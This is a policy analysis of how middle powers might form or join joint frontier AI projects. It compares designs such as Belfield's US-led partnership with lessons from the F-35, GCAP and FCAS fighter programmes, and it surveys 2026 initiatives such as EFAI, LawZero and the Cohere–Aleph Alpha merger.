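Belfield, then at Cambridge University, proposed a project that would take this exchange much further. The United States would lead a public-private partnership with allies such as Britain, the Netherlands, France, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. The computing clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them and vet the staff. He thinks voting would risk deadlock or leave Washington outvoted, so the US government would probably make decisions itself after notifying or consulting its partners.

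The partnership would start with a pilot in which members jointly order the next generation of chips, build one cluster and train one model. If that went well, they would repeat the process every year or two with more money, and chipmakers might eventually sell their best chips to the partnership before selling them to others. Members could use the model through a central service, or the partnership could send the weights to licensed organisations in each country.

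This design would provide the best defence available, because an attacker would have to strike the United States itself. The project wouldn't need export licences for its chips. Belfield also thinks it would worry China less than a purely American project, because Washington would find it hard to plan a surprise attack with several allied governments and companies involved. China might still see it as an attempt to lock in the lead of the countries that already restrict its chip supply.

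The members would have the least protection against the United States, which would lead the project. Belfield concedes that Washington may not want to share the benefits with anyone. He relies on the allies' freedom to complain or withdraw, but this would be a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because a government that left would leave its share of the chips in America and lose access to the model its researchers had helped train. Even without a quarrel, an order like the one of June 2026, which applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, could shut allied scientists out of a laboratory their governments had helped pay for.

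In a project without the United States, members could vote on its direction, keep the chips on their own land and hold the model weights. But they would get weaker promises of defence and supply, and Washington could use its existing guarantees to pressure them. Belfield calls this option very much second best. He thinks it is most useful as a threat, because allies that could credibly build their own model might persuade Washington to include them on better terms.

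He wrote before an American order cut allies off from a frontier model. The order weakens his case for putting the project on American soil, but it does not make the alternative any better defended. States that mainly fear invasion would still have reason to choose the American-led version, while those that mainly fear American pressure would choose the other. A single project would struggle to satisfy both Poland and Canada, for example, unless the Poles trusted a European defence more than they do now.

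Members could need fewer guarantees if the project were harder to destroy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI industry resilient enough to withstand attacks. Mazarr lists hiding, dispersing and hardening sites, and adding active defences, as protective measures. Middle powers could do the same, but they have fewer sites to lose and would have to fund air defences and chips from the same budgets.

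### "Vassal's Wager"

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* uses the term "Vassal's Wager" for allying with a superpower in the hope that it wins the race to superintelligence and then respects its ally's sovereignty. The paper considers this unsafe because the superpower would have to win, keep control of its AI and avoid a devastating war with its rivals, and the ally would still have no recourse if it were mistreated. If these three conditions and good treatment afterwards each had an independent 70% chance, the wager would succeed about 24% of the time. These probabilities are invented, and the conditions may not be independent, since a country that won by a wide margin might find war easier to avoid, but the wager can be unlikely to succeed even when each condition is likely to be met.

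On this view, Belfield's project is a version of the wager with better terms, because the allies would help build the AI that made their protector too powerful to challenge. A project without the United States has problems too. The paper gives middle powers little chance of competing, and a second project would add another possible source of AI that escapes human control.

A follow-up paper, *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, therefore proposes that these countries work together to stop anyone from building it. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and refuse to import their AI services. States that continued dangerous research would face escalating penalties, from targeted sanctions to complete economic isolation. All members would act at the same time, so that no single member would bear the retaliation alone.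 In extreme cases, members could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to self-defence.

The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The rich American allies could meet the first condition but not the second, because the EU, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia together have less than a tenth of the world's people. The EU and India would narrowly meet both, so India, which has no American security guarantee to lose, would have a decisive role.

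Whether this plan or an ordinary alliance makes more sense depends largely on how superintelligence would arrive. If AI automated its own research and one country's lead kept growing, the protector would soon need nothing from its allies, and they could put little trust in its promises. Mazarr expects progress to come in many steps and at different speeds in different fields, with years between a discovery and its use. Protectors would then still need allied factories, bases and markets, so allies could keep bargaining. That is closer to the world Chatham House has in mind when it calls the UAE "a valued partner, not a vassal state".

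Even a government that accepted the darker forecast would find the agreement hard to join. It would have to give up American AI at once, without a model of its own to replace it, and accept more American retaliation than a joint project would probably provoke. Japan, for example, would have to help isolate the United States economically while relying on American troops to defend it against China. The agreement's final threat is force in self-defence, which would be even harder to believe from a state in that position. According to the proposal, diplomacy and trade might be enough if countries joined early, but that is when governments would have the least evidence that superintelligence was coming.

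## What keeps members in a joint project: lessons from combat aircraft

The members of a joint AI project would pay for years before they had a frontier model to use. Leicht expects their early enthusiasm to fade in that time and individual members to try to leave, some for an American offer. Anirudh Suri, an Indian technology investor, describes the same danger in *Digital swing states* (Hindustan Times) and points out that middle powers have already sought individual deals over tariffs. Joint combat aircraft programs provide the best record of allies trying to hold such a project together, because the aircraft cost tens of billions and take well over a decade to develop.

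### How a project unravels

Suppose five states split Leicht's $500 billion equally, so each pays $100 billion, and each expects the finished model to be worth $150 billion to it. A state that has just joined would gain $50 billion by staying to the end. If Washington then offers it access to American models worth $80 billion, the state leaves.

If each state had paid a nonrefundable $40 billion on joining, it would owe only $60 billion more. Staying would then be worth $90 billion, which is more than the American offer. Any nonrefundable deposit above $30 billion would be enough to keep it in. A refundable deposit would not, because a departing member would get its $40 billion back as well as the benefits of the American offer.

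One departure makes the next more likely. If a member leaves anyway, perhaps after an election, the other four have to cover its unpaid share. Each would then turn down the same American offer only if it had already paid in more than $44 billion. After two departures, the threshold would be more than $58 billion.

Leicht wants members to commit more than half of their resources at the start, in a form they can't recover if they leave. With these invented numbers, that means just over $50 billion each, which would keep the project going after one member left but not after two.

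A deposit like this is a commitment device, an arrangement that makes leaving costly so that partners can rely on one another. It helps keep members from leaving for a better offer, but it works less well when they come to expect less from the project itself. If members who had paid $50 billion came to think the model would be worth only $120 billion, staying would bring them $70 billion, and they would take the American offer.

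### The F-35: a project the protector runs

Eight US allies helped pay to develop the F-35: Britain, Italy, the Netherlands, Turkey, Canada, Australia, Denmark and Norway. Britain put in about $2 billion and the smallest contributors about $125 million each. In return, their companies could compete for contracts on the jet, which the Pentagon manages and the American company Lockheed Martin builds.

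The partners have a joint board, which changed the yearly estimates of Dutch and American purchases by mutual consent in a decision reproduced on berthub.eu. But Washington controls what its partners may see. Australia, Britain and the Netherlands signed an agreement to help test the jet, which let their staff take part only "subject to U.S. national disclosure laws, regulations, and policies" (U.S. Department of State, *Joint Strike Fighter Program*, 2014).

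Leaving the programme costs money. Canada had promised $550 million over the life of the programme, and its partners had built that sum into their plans for development and tooling. A Canadian official told MPs that withdrawal would not be "automatic or free" and that the cost would be significant, according to openparliament.ca. Plans to buy the jet were less binding. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Netherlands planned to buy 85 and that Turkey intended to commit to about 100. The Dutch government cut its order to 37 in 2013 but remained a partner.

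In 2017 Turkey agreed to buy the S-400, a Russian air defence system. American officials warned that Russia could use it to learn how to detect the F-35, a fighter jet that Turkey was helping to build. The first S-400 parts arrived in July 2019, and the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme within a week. Turkish companies were then making more than 900 parts for the aircraft, and the Pentagon moved that work elsewhere at an estimated cost of $500 million to $600 million. Turkey never received its jets, though President Erdoğan said it had already paid $1.4 billion.

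Washington punished Turkey by expelling it from the joint aircraft project, but Turkey stayed in NATO and kept its security guarantee. This suggests that a protector is more willing to expel an ally from shared work than to stop defending it. Belfield's American-led AI partnership would give Washington the same option.

Other partners have since worried about relying on American software updates and spare parts. After Washington paused its help to Ukraine in March 2025, rumours spread that it could disable allied F-35s remotely, which the Pentagon denied. A Danish politician who had helped to choose the jet said he regretted it. Yet that October, although Trump still wanted Greenland, Denmark announced that it would buy 16 more. Its pilots were already trained and its bases equipped for the F-35, and introducing a second type would have been slow and expensive. The F-35 programme is good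 at keeping members, mainly because they depend on the country that leads it.

### GCAP: protected states without the protector

Britain, Italy and Japan are building their own fighter, the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), which they want in service from 2035. All three rely on American security guarantees. Leicht doubts that three states, including Britain and Japan, would reliably join an independent AI project. GCAP is evidence that the need for protection doesn't by itself keep such states out of independent projects.

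When Japan wanted to develop its own fighter in the 1980s, the United States pressed it to adapt the American F-16 instead, secured about 40% of the work for American companies and then withheld some of the flight-control software. But when the three governments announced GCAP in December 2022, the Pentagon supported it in a joint statement with Japan.

The chance of losing the security guarantee by joining (d in the decision model) was therefore close to zero. GCAP doesn't threaten an American lead, and all three members also buy the F-35, of which Japan plans to have 147. A frontier AI project, by contrast, would try to match what American companies sell, and its members might stop buying from them. GCAP shows that Japan will join an independent project that Washington accepts, but not what Japan would do if Washington objected.

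The members pay in stages. The joint GCAP agency gave the developers a £686 million contract in April 2026 and a £4.6 billion contract in July ($6.1 billion, according to Kington's *Multibillion-dollar contract secures ‘major step forward’ for GCAP fighter jet*, 2026). The second contract runs for only 18 months, according to 24tv.ua's *Великобритания, Италия и Япония выделили 4,6 миллиарда фунтов на истребитель шестого поколения* (2026). Britain has separately budgeted £8.6 billion for GCAP over four years.

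The *Convention on the Establishment of the Global Combat Air Programme*, a treaty published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, sets out how the member governments run the programme. Each government has the same number of representatives on a steering committee, and the agency's chief executive and directors must come from different countries. Britain hosts the headquarters but may not search, requisition or expropriate the organisation's property. New members can join only with the consent of all existing members.

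Under the convention, a member could probably leave at the end of a phase without losing much beyond what it had already spent. It must first consult the others and then give notice, and its withdrawal takes effect 12 months later. It has to meet its commitments until then, and afterwards it remains liable for any outstanding costs and bound by its duties of secrecy. But the convention sets no exit fee, leaves the details to a further arrangement, and provides only for consultation if governments disagree about what it means.

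The companies are tied together more tightly. Britain's BAE Systems, Italy's Leonardo and a Japanese firm own equal shares of Edgewing, which will keep authority over the design for as long as the aircraft flies, according to Airforce Technology's *Edgewing opens Turin hub for GCAP fighter programme*. Edgewing is setting up an engineering centre in each country, and each centre will specialise in certain subsystems, according to Report.az's *Japan-UK-Italy venture to open fighter development center in Japan in 2027* (2026). A country that left would have the knowledge from its own centre but not a complete aircraft.

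### FCAS: money without a leader

France and Germany launched the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) in 2017, and Spain joined in 2019. They planned a fighter, accompanying drones and a shared data network, at an estimated total cost of about €100 billion. By June 2026 they had committed roughly €3.4 billion and had not built a flying prototype.

France's Dassault led work on the FCAS fighter, with Airbus representing Germany and Spain. Dassault sold the Rafale, and Airbus sold the competing Eurofighter. The French Dispatch's *The Death of FCAS*, a newsletter article sympathetic to Dassault, traces much of the trouble to Spain's entry. Dassault's share of the work fell to a third, and disputes went to three national procurement agencies, two of which were Airbus's customers, so Dassault could be outvoted on the fighter it was leading.

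The companies also fought over know-how. Airbus wanted a final say over the flight controls, cockpit and stealth features, and wanted every partner to be free to use the shared technology in later national projects. It accused Dassault of trying to reduce it to a supplier. Eric Trappier, Dassault's chief executive, asked what would happen if he handed over his company's expertise and the governments then cancelled the programme: "how would I be protected from the competition?" A company that expects the project to fail withholds expertise the project needs, which makes failure more likely.

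The governments disagreed about the aircraft too. In February, Chancellor Friedrich Merz said France needed a jet that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier, and Germany did not, according to Space Daily's *Airbus says will back two new European fighter jets 'if clients request'* (2026). President Macron's office replied that these needs had been part of the plan from the start. The American guarantee probably widened the gap between the two countries' needs. Germany has ordered 35 F-35s to carry American nuclear bombs, so it doesn't need a European jet for that, while France relies on its own nuclear weapons.

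On 8 June 2026 France and Germany announced that they had abandoned the joint fighter, though parts of the programme, including the data network, may continue. Ending the fighter cost the partners little. Space War's *France to keep working on fighter jet through 2040* reports the French defence minister saying that almost all of the 2.5 billion invested would be useful for a French jet. The money already invested therefore gave France hardly any reason to stay.

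Germany is still looking for a replacement for the FCAS fighter. Tech Times' *Germany Kills €100 Billion FCAS Fighter at ILA Berlin* (2026) lists ordering more F-35s among its options, so a government dissatisfied with a joint project can buy its protector's aircraft instead. On 30 November Merz said the two alternatives were joining GCAP and developing a new aircraft with European partners such as Sweden, according to Yeni Şafak's *Merz says Germany, Italy will discuss sixth-generation fighter jet program* (2026).

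### The price of joining late

Germany's approach to GCAP is a useful test of Leicht's plan to let Britain, Japan and South Korea in later at a higher price. Britain invited Germany to explore joining in October 2026. Italy has offered observer status, which its defence ministry calls a step towards full membership, and Germany expects to decide by the end of March, according to UA.News' *Italy offers Germany observer status in GCAP*.

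Joining GCAP would be difficult for Germany because BAE, Leonardo and Mitsubishi have already divided much of the work among themselves, according to HotNews.ro's *Germania discută cu Italia şi Japonia*. German money would cut the others' costs, but reopening the division could delay the jet. Airbus doesn't want to be a junior partner, according to *Airbus sondiert mögliche Rollen in GCAP-Konsortium* (2026). Its employees at Manching, in Bavaria, have rejected GCAP and want a national fighter that foreign partners could join later, according to Satam's *German Airbus Workers and Lawmakers Push Back Against Joining GCAP* (2026).

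Japan or South Korea might react in the same way to an AI project whose founders had already chosen the leaders and placed the data centres. A high entry price rewards the states that took the early risk, but it would also make an American offer look better to latecomers. Leicht's coalition could reserve some contracts and board seats for latecomers, though this would leave founders with less.

### Four commitment devices

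| Device | Aircraft example | What a departing member loses | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | GCAP convention | Its vote, and any money it still owes | Short notice, and no court to enforce the terms |
| Jointly owned company | Edgewing | Its influence over the design | Owners who are also rivals |
| Forfeited contributions | Payments towards the F-35 | Money already spent | The member can reuse what it paid for |
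| Divided work | GCAP's engineering centres | Access to the parts that others make | A rich leader can move the work elsewhere |

A treaty can bind its members much more tightly than GCAP's does, even when the project turns out badly. The British-French agreement of 1962 to build the Concorde airliner had no exit clause. When a new British government wanted to cancel the aircraft in 1964, its lawyers warned that France could sue for heavy damages, and Britain stayed. Apart from a few leased flights, only the two countries' national airlines ever flew Concorde in regular service.

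When partners divide the work on a joint project, a company can keep doing its share after its government withdraws. Britain's government left the first Airbus airliner project in 1969, but Hawker Siddeley, the company that designed the wings, carried on at its own expense. Britain rejoined ten years later. Dividing the work is most likely to hold a project together when each partner makes something the others need and can't quickly replace. Turkey's parts could be replaced, and the Pentagon was willing to pay to do it.

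The devices also depend on one another. FCAS divided its work on paper but had no jointly owned company to settle disputes, so each firm treated the division as a fight over who would own the results. Dassault led work on which its partners could overrule it. GCAP's equal shares avoid that problem, though Edgewing hasn't yet faced a serious cost overrun or a member that wants a different aircraft.

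### What members could put beyond their own reach

Leicht's proposal would keep members in the project mostly by making any state that left forfeit its contributions. Members would provide money, talent and access to infrastructure, and receive shares in the laboratory that they couldn't cash in early. He compares this ownership to that of Airbus, where governments carried the early risk and owned part of a valuable company. If the project succeeded, members could sell some of their shares to private investors.

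Money is the easiest of the three to commit. Members could pay it into a jointly owned company under a treaty that ruled out refunds. But more than half of $500 billion is over 40 times GCAP's July contract, and all three aircraft programmes paid in stages so that governments could check progress before spending more. Leicht admits that his version would be politically difficult. In a cheaper variant, members would always pay some months ahead. In the five-state example, if the money were due evenly over four years, paying about 15 months ahead would stop the first departure.

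Infrastructure is harder to commit, because a data centre stays on its host's land. A state that hosted a large share of the chips and then left would lose its shares in the laboratory but could keep the chips. If the chips had immunity from seizure like that in the GCAP convention, keeping them would breach a treaty, which might be enough to deter Canada or Norway in ordinary times. Spreading the chips across several hosts would limit the damage but slow training. Members can't commit talent at all, since researchers can resign.

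As a political safeguard, Leicht also proposes that each government appoint a senior "project czar" with a skilled team to keep the laboratory and the treasury informed about each other's limits. These officials would stay out of the technical work, and one small group of founders would have the authority to run it. This would avoid a leadership quarrel like the one in FCAS. His proposal to buy out firms such as Mistral and Cohere would also help, because a company that no longer has its own model to sell has less reason to hide what it knows.

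The aircraft cases suggest that a deposit would help keep members of Leicht's project from leaving for an American offer, but would not protect it against a dispute over purpose. Some members might want a model for their armed forces and others one for industry, and AI may become unpopular with voters in some countries sooner than in others. Members would need to settle those questions before paying their deposits. GCAP's members did this for their aircraft better than FCAS's members did.

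### Where aircraft are a poor guide

Combat aircraft have known buyers. The governments that pay for GCAP will also buy the aircraft, to replace jets that are wearing out. A shared AI model would have some government users, but companies could prefer an American one. Leicht accepts that members might have to protect the model from competition at first, which would give companies a reason to lobby their governments to leave.

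Rival aircraft also take a long time to develop. A jet that enters service in 2035 can fly for decades, whereas Leicht thinks that reaching the AI frontier "helps for about three months". Members of an AI project would have to keep paying, because each new generation of models would need new chips. A deposit made in chips would do less to keep members in the project as the chips aged. But members would have something to show their voters much sooner than in a fighter programme. Leicht expects a rudimentary model within months of the first clusters starting and a frontier model perhaps within two years of launch.

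The way aircraft projects divide work would suit AI development badly. Engineers can build a wing in one country and an engine in another, but a frontier training run needs its chips and researchers working closely on one system. *After FCAS* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CSDS, proposes that Europeans share engines and a digital network while keeping their aircraft national. The AI equivalent would be shared data centres and training data with separate national models, much like the "Common Compute Reserve" that Suri recommends. If a member left such an arrangement, neither it nor the others would lose much. But splitting the chips among several models would give up the scale that a frontier project needs.

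The biggest difference between fighter programmes and AI projects is that a model can be copied. A country that leaves a fighter programme midway doesn't get a finished aircraft, but a member with a copy of the model's weights could leave an AI project with its main product. Giving every member the weights to protect them from the host would therefore remove much of the penalty for leaving. The reason to stay would then have to be access to the next model, so members would reconsider their membership each time the project released one.

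## Which states have joined so far, and why

No joint AI project has yet run long enough for a member to withdraw. Between April and December 2026, governments outside the United States and China backed four shared initiatives: a European research laboratory, a Canadian non-profit with German funding, a merger of two AI companies, and Canada's entry into Europe's supercomputer network. Only the laboratory comes close to being a full joint project, but the other three still show which partners states with security guarantees will commit to.

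### The European Future AI Initiative

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. The French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), describes a pool of public computing capacity and private investment that will support one laboratory. Its researchers will do work that is too expensive for a university team and too far from the market for most investors. They plan to study models that predict how a physical scene will change, new learning methods, simulation, and tools that speed up science.

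The French presidency values the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion, of which about €800 million should come from private partners over five years. The founding partners are AMD, an American chipmaker, and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of the German group that owns the supermarket chain Lidl. According to Libnanews, they will contribute money, computing time and engineering help, and the founders have not disclosed how much cash the laboratory will receive.

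The governments are studying whether to provide 100 million hours of chip time a year for five years, mostly by reserving time on public machines. That would keep about 11,400 chips running continuously, a little under half the number in Germany's Jupiter supercomputer. The founders have not said which countries would supply the hours or how many chips the laboratory could use at once. Hours spread across several sites would suit only smaller experiments.

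Two legal bodies will run the project. The states are forming a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, an EU legal form for shared digital projects, to hold the computing time. The consortium will own the laboratory, a non-profit company that will hire the researchers and choose what they work on. Governments would therefore control the resources and leave technical decisions to scientists, much as Leicht recommends. The founders promise open science and hope to create start-ups, but they have not settled who may reuse the results.

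The laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027, when the founders also expect to name more contributors. Before then, each state has to complete its national procedures for joining the consortium. So far the seven states have declared an intention to join, but none has made a payment that would be costly to abandon.

EFAI looks like the successor to a more ambitious plan. *Frontier AI initiative*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels research organisation, describes a non-profit that France, Germany and the Commission wanted to launch in early 2026 to "develop models that push the frontiers of AI". If the two are the same project, it started at least eight months late, gained five more member states and shifted its emphasis towards research on new approaches. The older plan was open to partners outside the EU, and CFG suggested Canada, Switzerland and Britain.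 None of the three is a founder of EFAI, although a researcher from Zurich sits on its advisory committee in a personal capacity.

### What Canada and Germany have done together

On 16 September 2026 Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million (about $220 million) for LawZero, a Montreal non-profit founded in 2025 by Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues. Canada promised C$150 million and Germany €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. LawZero is developing Scientist AI, a system that would reason and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. One intended use is as a guardrail for today's frontier models, most of which are American.

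The funding from Canada and Germany will pay for researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing capacity in Canada. The two governments don't seem to share control of LawZero, which chose to be a non-profit partly to insulate itself from government pressure, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

The two governments also backed a merger. In April 2026 Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models for businesses, agreed to take over Aleph Alpha, a German firm many had seen as the country's answer to OpenAI. The combined company would be worth about $20 billion and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. Schwarz Group, a large shareholder in Aleph Alpha, pledged about $600 million. In September the companies were still waiting for regulators to approve the deal, according to ITPro's *No government or enterprise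 should have to choose between capable AI*.

Aleph Alpha stopped trying to build ever larger models in 2024, when its founder argued that a purely European language model no longer made business sense. Germany therefore gave up little by letting Canada's Cohere buy it. The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha* reports that Berlin plans to be an anchor customer and to favour such systems in public purchasing. Canada keeps more control. BetaKit's *Cohere to acquire Germany’s Aleph Alpha in sovereign AI play* cites a source close to the deal who said that Cohere would stay majority Canadian-owned and keep its intellectual property in Canada.

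On 29 October the Canadian government bought a $1.6 billion stake in Cohere, the country's leading AI company. This was more than ten times what Canada put into the laboratory it funds with Germany. Potter (2026), in *Ottawa's $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise*, reported that Cohere had promised to remain Canadian and that the funding round could reach $7 billion.

Canada joined Europe's shared supercomputer network, the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC). Canadian researchers and companies can now apply for time on 14 supercomputers, including Jupiter. Evan Solomon, the Canadian AI minister, told BetaKit that his government would be open to adding to the network a public AI supercomputer it is building under a C$890 million programme. Users share the machines but train their own models.

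### States that have built alone

Japan and South Korea have spent their money at home. Japan's planned Noetra cluster would have more than twice as many chips as EFAI's proposed computing hours would require. In August 2025, the South Korean government chose five groups to build national models and set a target of at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. The government drops the weaker groups in stages. In October 2025, Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 chips to the government and some of the country's largest companies.

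India approved its own programme, the IndiaAI Mission, in March 2024, with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years. The government subsidises the use of some 38,000 chips and has picked companies to train models in Indian languages. One of them, Sarvam AI, released a model with 105 billion parameters in February 2026.

Britain joined EuroHPC in 2024 but has not joined EFAI, and most of its recent AI work with other middle powers concerns testing and security. Australia shares narrow military AI through AUKUS. In November 2025 it also agreed a technology partnership with Canada and India that covers the use of AI but includes no plan for a common model.

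In the table, "Shared projects" means projects with other middle powers. The EU joined Pax Silica on behalf of all seven EFAI founders.

| State | Security tie | Shared projects | Separate US deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | NATO since 2023; long border with Russia | EFAI, EuroHPC | Pax Silica (EU); icebreakers |
| France | NATO; own nuclear weapons | EFAI, EuroHPC | Pax Silica (EU) |
| Germany | NATO; US troops and nuclear weapons | EFAI, EuroHPC, LawZero, backing for Cohere's merger | Pax Silica (EU); F-35s |
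| Italy | NATO; US troops and nuclear weapons | EFAI, EuroHPC | Pax Silica (EU); F-35s |
| Luxembourg | NATO | EFAI, EuroHPC | Pax Silica (EU) |
| Netherlands | NATO; US nuclear weapons | EFAI, EuroHPC | Pax Silica (EU); F-35s |
| Poland | NATO; US troops; borders Russia and Belarus | EFAI, EuroHPC | Pax Silica (EU); large arms purchases |
| Canada | NATO; joint air defence with the US | LawZero, stake in Cohere, EuroHPC | Exemption from many US arms licences |
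| Britain | NATO; own nuclear weapons | EuroHPC | Technology Prosperity Deal; AUKUS; Pax Silica |
| Japan | US treaty and bases | None | Technology Prosperity Deal; Pax Silica |
| South Korea | US treaty and troops | None | Technology Prosperity Deal; submarines; Pax Silica |
| Australia | US treaty | None building AI | AUKUS; Pax Silica |
| India | No guarantee | None building AI | Pax Silica |

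### Poland and the limits of the guarantee explanation

All seven founders of EFAI belong to NATO, so having an American security guarantee doesn't by itself keep a state out of a joint project. Relying heavily on that guarantee doesn't either. Most experts believe that Germany, Italy and the Netherlands host American nuclear weapons. Poland hosts thousands of American troops and has bought American jets, helicopters and tanks since Russia became a more immediate threat, so it had at least as much reason as any other EU member to stay out.

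The founders' shared NATO membership doesn't show that a guarantee encourages joining either, because 23 of the EU's 27 members belong to NATO. Seven EU countries chosen at random would all be NATO members about 28% of the time.

Poland's decision to join is better evidence of how it expected Washington to react than of how much it values American protection. Suppose that, in the decision model's units, a project this small costs Poland 0.1 and brings it benefits worth 1, whether or not American AI remains available. If the American guarantee is worth 300, Poland gains from joining as long as it puts the chance of losing the guarantee below 0.3%. It joined, so it presumably thought Washington would hardly care. If it had thought the risk was 5%, as the model assumes for a frontier project, its expected loss would have been far larger than its gain.

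### Does the project have to be harmless to Washington?

A narrower explanation is that protected states join projects that don't threaten the protector's lead. All four undertakings fit this explanation. The budget for EFAI's first phase is less than a fifth of what Abecassis and colleagues expect a single frontier training run to cost in 2028. Its proposed chip time equals about 0.4% of the chips in Leicht's plan. Cohere has concentrated on smaller custom models for businesses. LawZero would make other companies' models safer, which American developers might welcome.

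American firms also earn money from these projects. AMD is a founding partner of EFAI, and Lilly (2026) reports in *AMD Wins Massive $450M Contract To Power Europe's LUMI-AI Computer* that it will supply the chips for EuroHPC's next flagship machine, due in Finland in the second half of 2027. This gives AMD a reason to defend the project in Washington, as Leicht hopes Nvidia would defend a larger one. But AMD must also obey American export controls. If EFAI began to look like a rival, the US government could make AMD withhold some of the chips and engineering help it provides.

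The explanation is plausible, but governments that were short of money and did not fear Washington would also start small and buy chips from the companies that make the best ones. The four projects therefore don't show whether caution or lack of money explains these choices.

Japan and South Korea further complicate the idea that fear of annoying the United States holds allies back. South Korea is asking its companies to come within 5% of the best models in the world, which challenges American developers more directly than research on models of the physical world does. It would be odd for a government with that fear to announce such a target. However, Washington may object more to coalitions than to national programmes. The State Department's draft letter about "duplicative initiatives" concerned what groups of states do together, so an ally could read it as allowing it to build its own model.

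Canada has been fairly open about its motives. Solomon told the *Financial Times* that the Cohere merger would give customers a choice between "the hyperscalers and the hegemon", The Decoder reports. Canada has also looked for new security partners. It became the first non-European country to join the EU's €150 billion loan programme for buying weapons jointly, according to The Deep Dive's *Canada Joins EU Defense Procurement Fund as First Non-European Partner*. The loans don't replace an American promise of defence, but they make Canada a little less exposed if relations with the United States get worse. Canada most closely resembles the moderately threatened state with an unreliable supplier, which the model predicts will join.

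### Explanations that have nothing to do with defence

EU membership predicts who founded EFAI better than any security tie. The consortium's legal form requires at least three EU member states, so Japan and South Korea could not have founded it on their own, nor could Canada and Germany. This may be why Canada is absent from EFAI, although it had held a summit with the EU a month earlier and was already funding a laboratory with Germany. Other states can join, but those outside the EU would be joining an institution that Europeans designed.

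EU membership doesn't explain why 20 of the 27 members stayed out. Croatia is not a founder, although Hürriyet Daily News reported that its prime minister attended the Paris summit. Spain isn't either, though it hosts one of EuroHPC's largest supercomputers. The three Baltic states are also absent. Their reliance on American troops might explain that, but Poland relies on them too. The Baltic states also have less computing capacity to offer, which is another possible reason.

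Low cost probably explains much of the founders' willingness to join. Governments would contribute time on machines they have already bought or ordered, and companies would provide most of the rest, so governments don't have to ask their parliaments for tens of billions of euros. Universities and companies also want those hours, but a government can reserve them without a large new budget. In the decision model, c is very low for EFAI's members.

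National champions, the companies a government favours as its own, also affect which states join. EFAI's planned research would compete very little with France's Mistral, which sells language models now. The same summit gave companies more attention than the laboratory. Hürriyet Daily News reports that 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth more than €3 billion, around three times EFAI's resources. Germany was more willing to share a language-model company after its own had stopped competing. Japan and South Korea still have several firms that want to build national models, and a common model would take public money and customers from them.

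Governments may also have chosen these subjects to protect their own companies. They have pooled supercomputers, safety research and science far from commercial use, but kept national control of the models their companies hope to sell. A project that avoids competing with Mistral will usually avoid competing with OpenAI too, so the four projects would look much the same whether governments wanted to protect their own companies or avoid upsetting Washington.

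Existing institutions seem to matter more than distance. Canadian researchers can use the Jupiter supercomputer, an ocean away, because EuroHPC already had rules for members, machines and applications. Japan and South Korea are close neighbours with similar fears, but they have no comparable body for sharing chips, and disputes over Japan's colonial rule have often disrupted their relations.

### What officials gave as reasons

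Officials have publicly talked mainly about dependence. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said at the Paris summit that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year and that Europe should invest where dependence was most dangerous. In the model's terms, she was saying that r, the chance of continued supply, had fallen. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes EFAI as part of an effort to rely less on American and Chinese providers.

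The June 2026 cut-off of Anthropic's models fits her argument, but some of the cooperation began earlier. France and Germany were already planning a shared laboratory, and Cohere and Aleph Alpha had announced their merger two months before the cut-off. The cut-off may have helped to attract the other five founders. It also came before Canada's decisions on LawZero, Cohere and EuroHPC, but Canada already wanted to depend less on the United States, so the timing is weak evidence that the cut-off caused those decisions.

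Poland's deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, told Super Express (*Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*) that the next breakthroughs should be made in Europe as well as used there, and that membership gave Poland a part in discussions about the future of European AI. These reasons have little to do with access. If the laboratory really publishes its results, outsiders will get them too, and taking part in those discussions may be worth more to Poland than any model.

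Canadian ministers cited several motives. Solomon said EuroHPC offered "a compute power no one can build alone". In LawZero's announcement (2026), he spoke of building AI "on Canadian terms", while Mélanie Joly, the industry minister, mentioned jobs and the economy. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, stressed safety, technological sovereignty and his country's partnership with Canada.

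None of these officials said that an American security guarantee had affected the choice, but that is not strong evidence that it didn't. A Polish minister who had checked that Washington would not object would have no reason to say so at a launch, and a Japanese minister who had stayed away to please Washington would have even less reason to admit it. The stated reasons are useful mostly because governments with very different defence needs all say they don't want to rely on a single foreign supplier.

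### India: nothing to lose, and still outside

India is the best available test of the idea that guarantees hold states back. It has no American guarantee to lose, so its S in the decision model is zero and its only expected loss is 2, from taking part. It would expect to gain 12 if its AI supplier is unreliable and 3 if the supplier is reliable, so the model predicts that India joins in both cases.

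India has instead built its own programme, with a budget close to EFAI's and more chips than EFAI would use for its proposed computing hours. It also joined Pax Silica in February 2026. Macron has shown interest in joint work with India, but the two countries have not announced a shared frontier model.

India could have several reasons for not joining. It is large enough to justify building its own models, particularly for languages that foreign companies serve badly. Its reluctance to join alliances may extend to AI, and the United States can still put pressure on it through chips and tariffs. The simplest possibility, which the model leaves out, is that no group of states has offered India an equal place in a project it wants.

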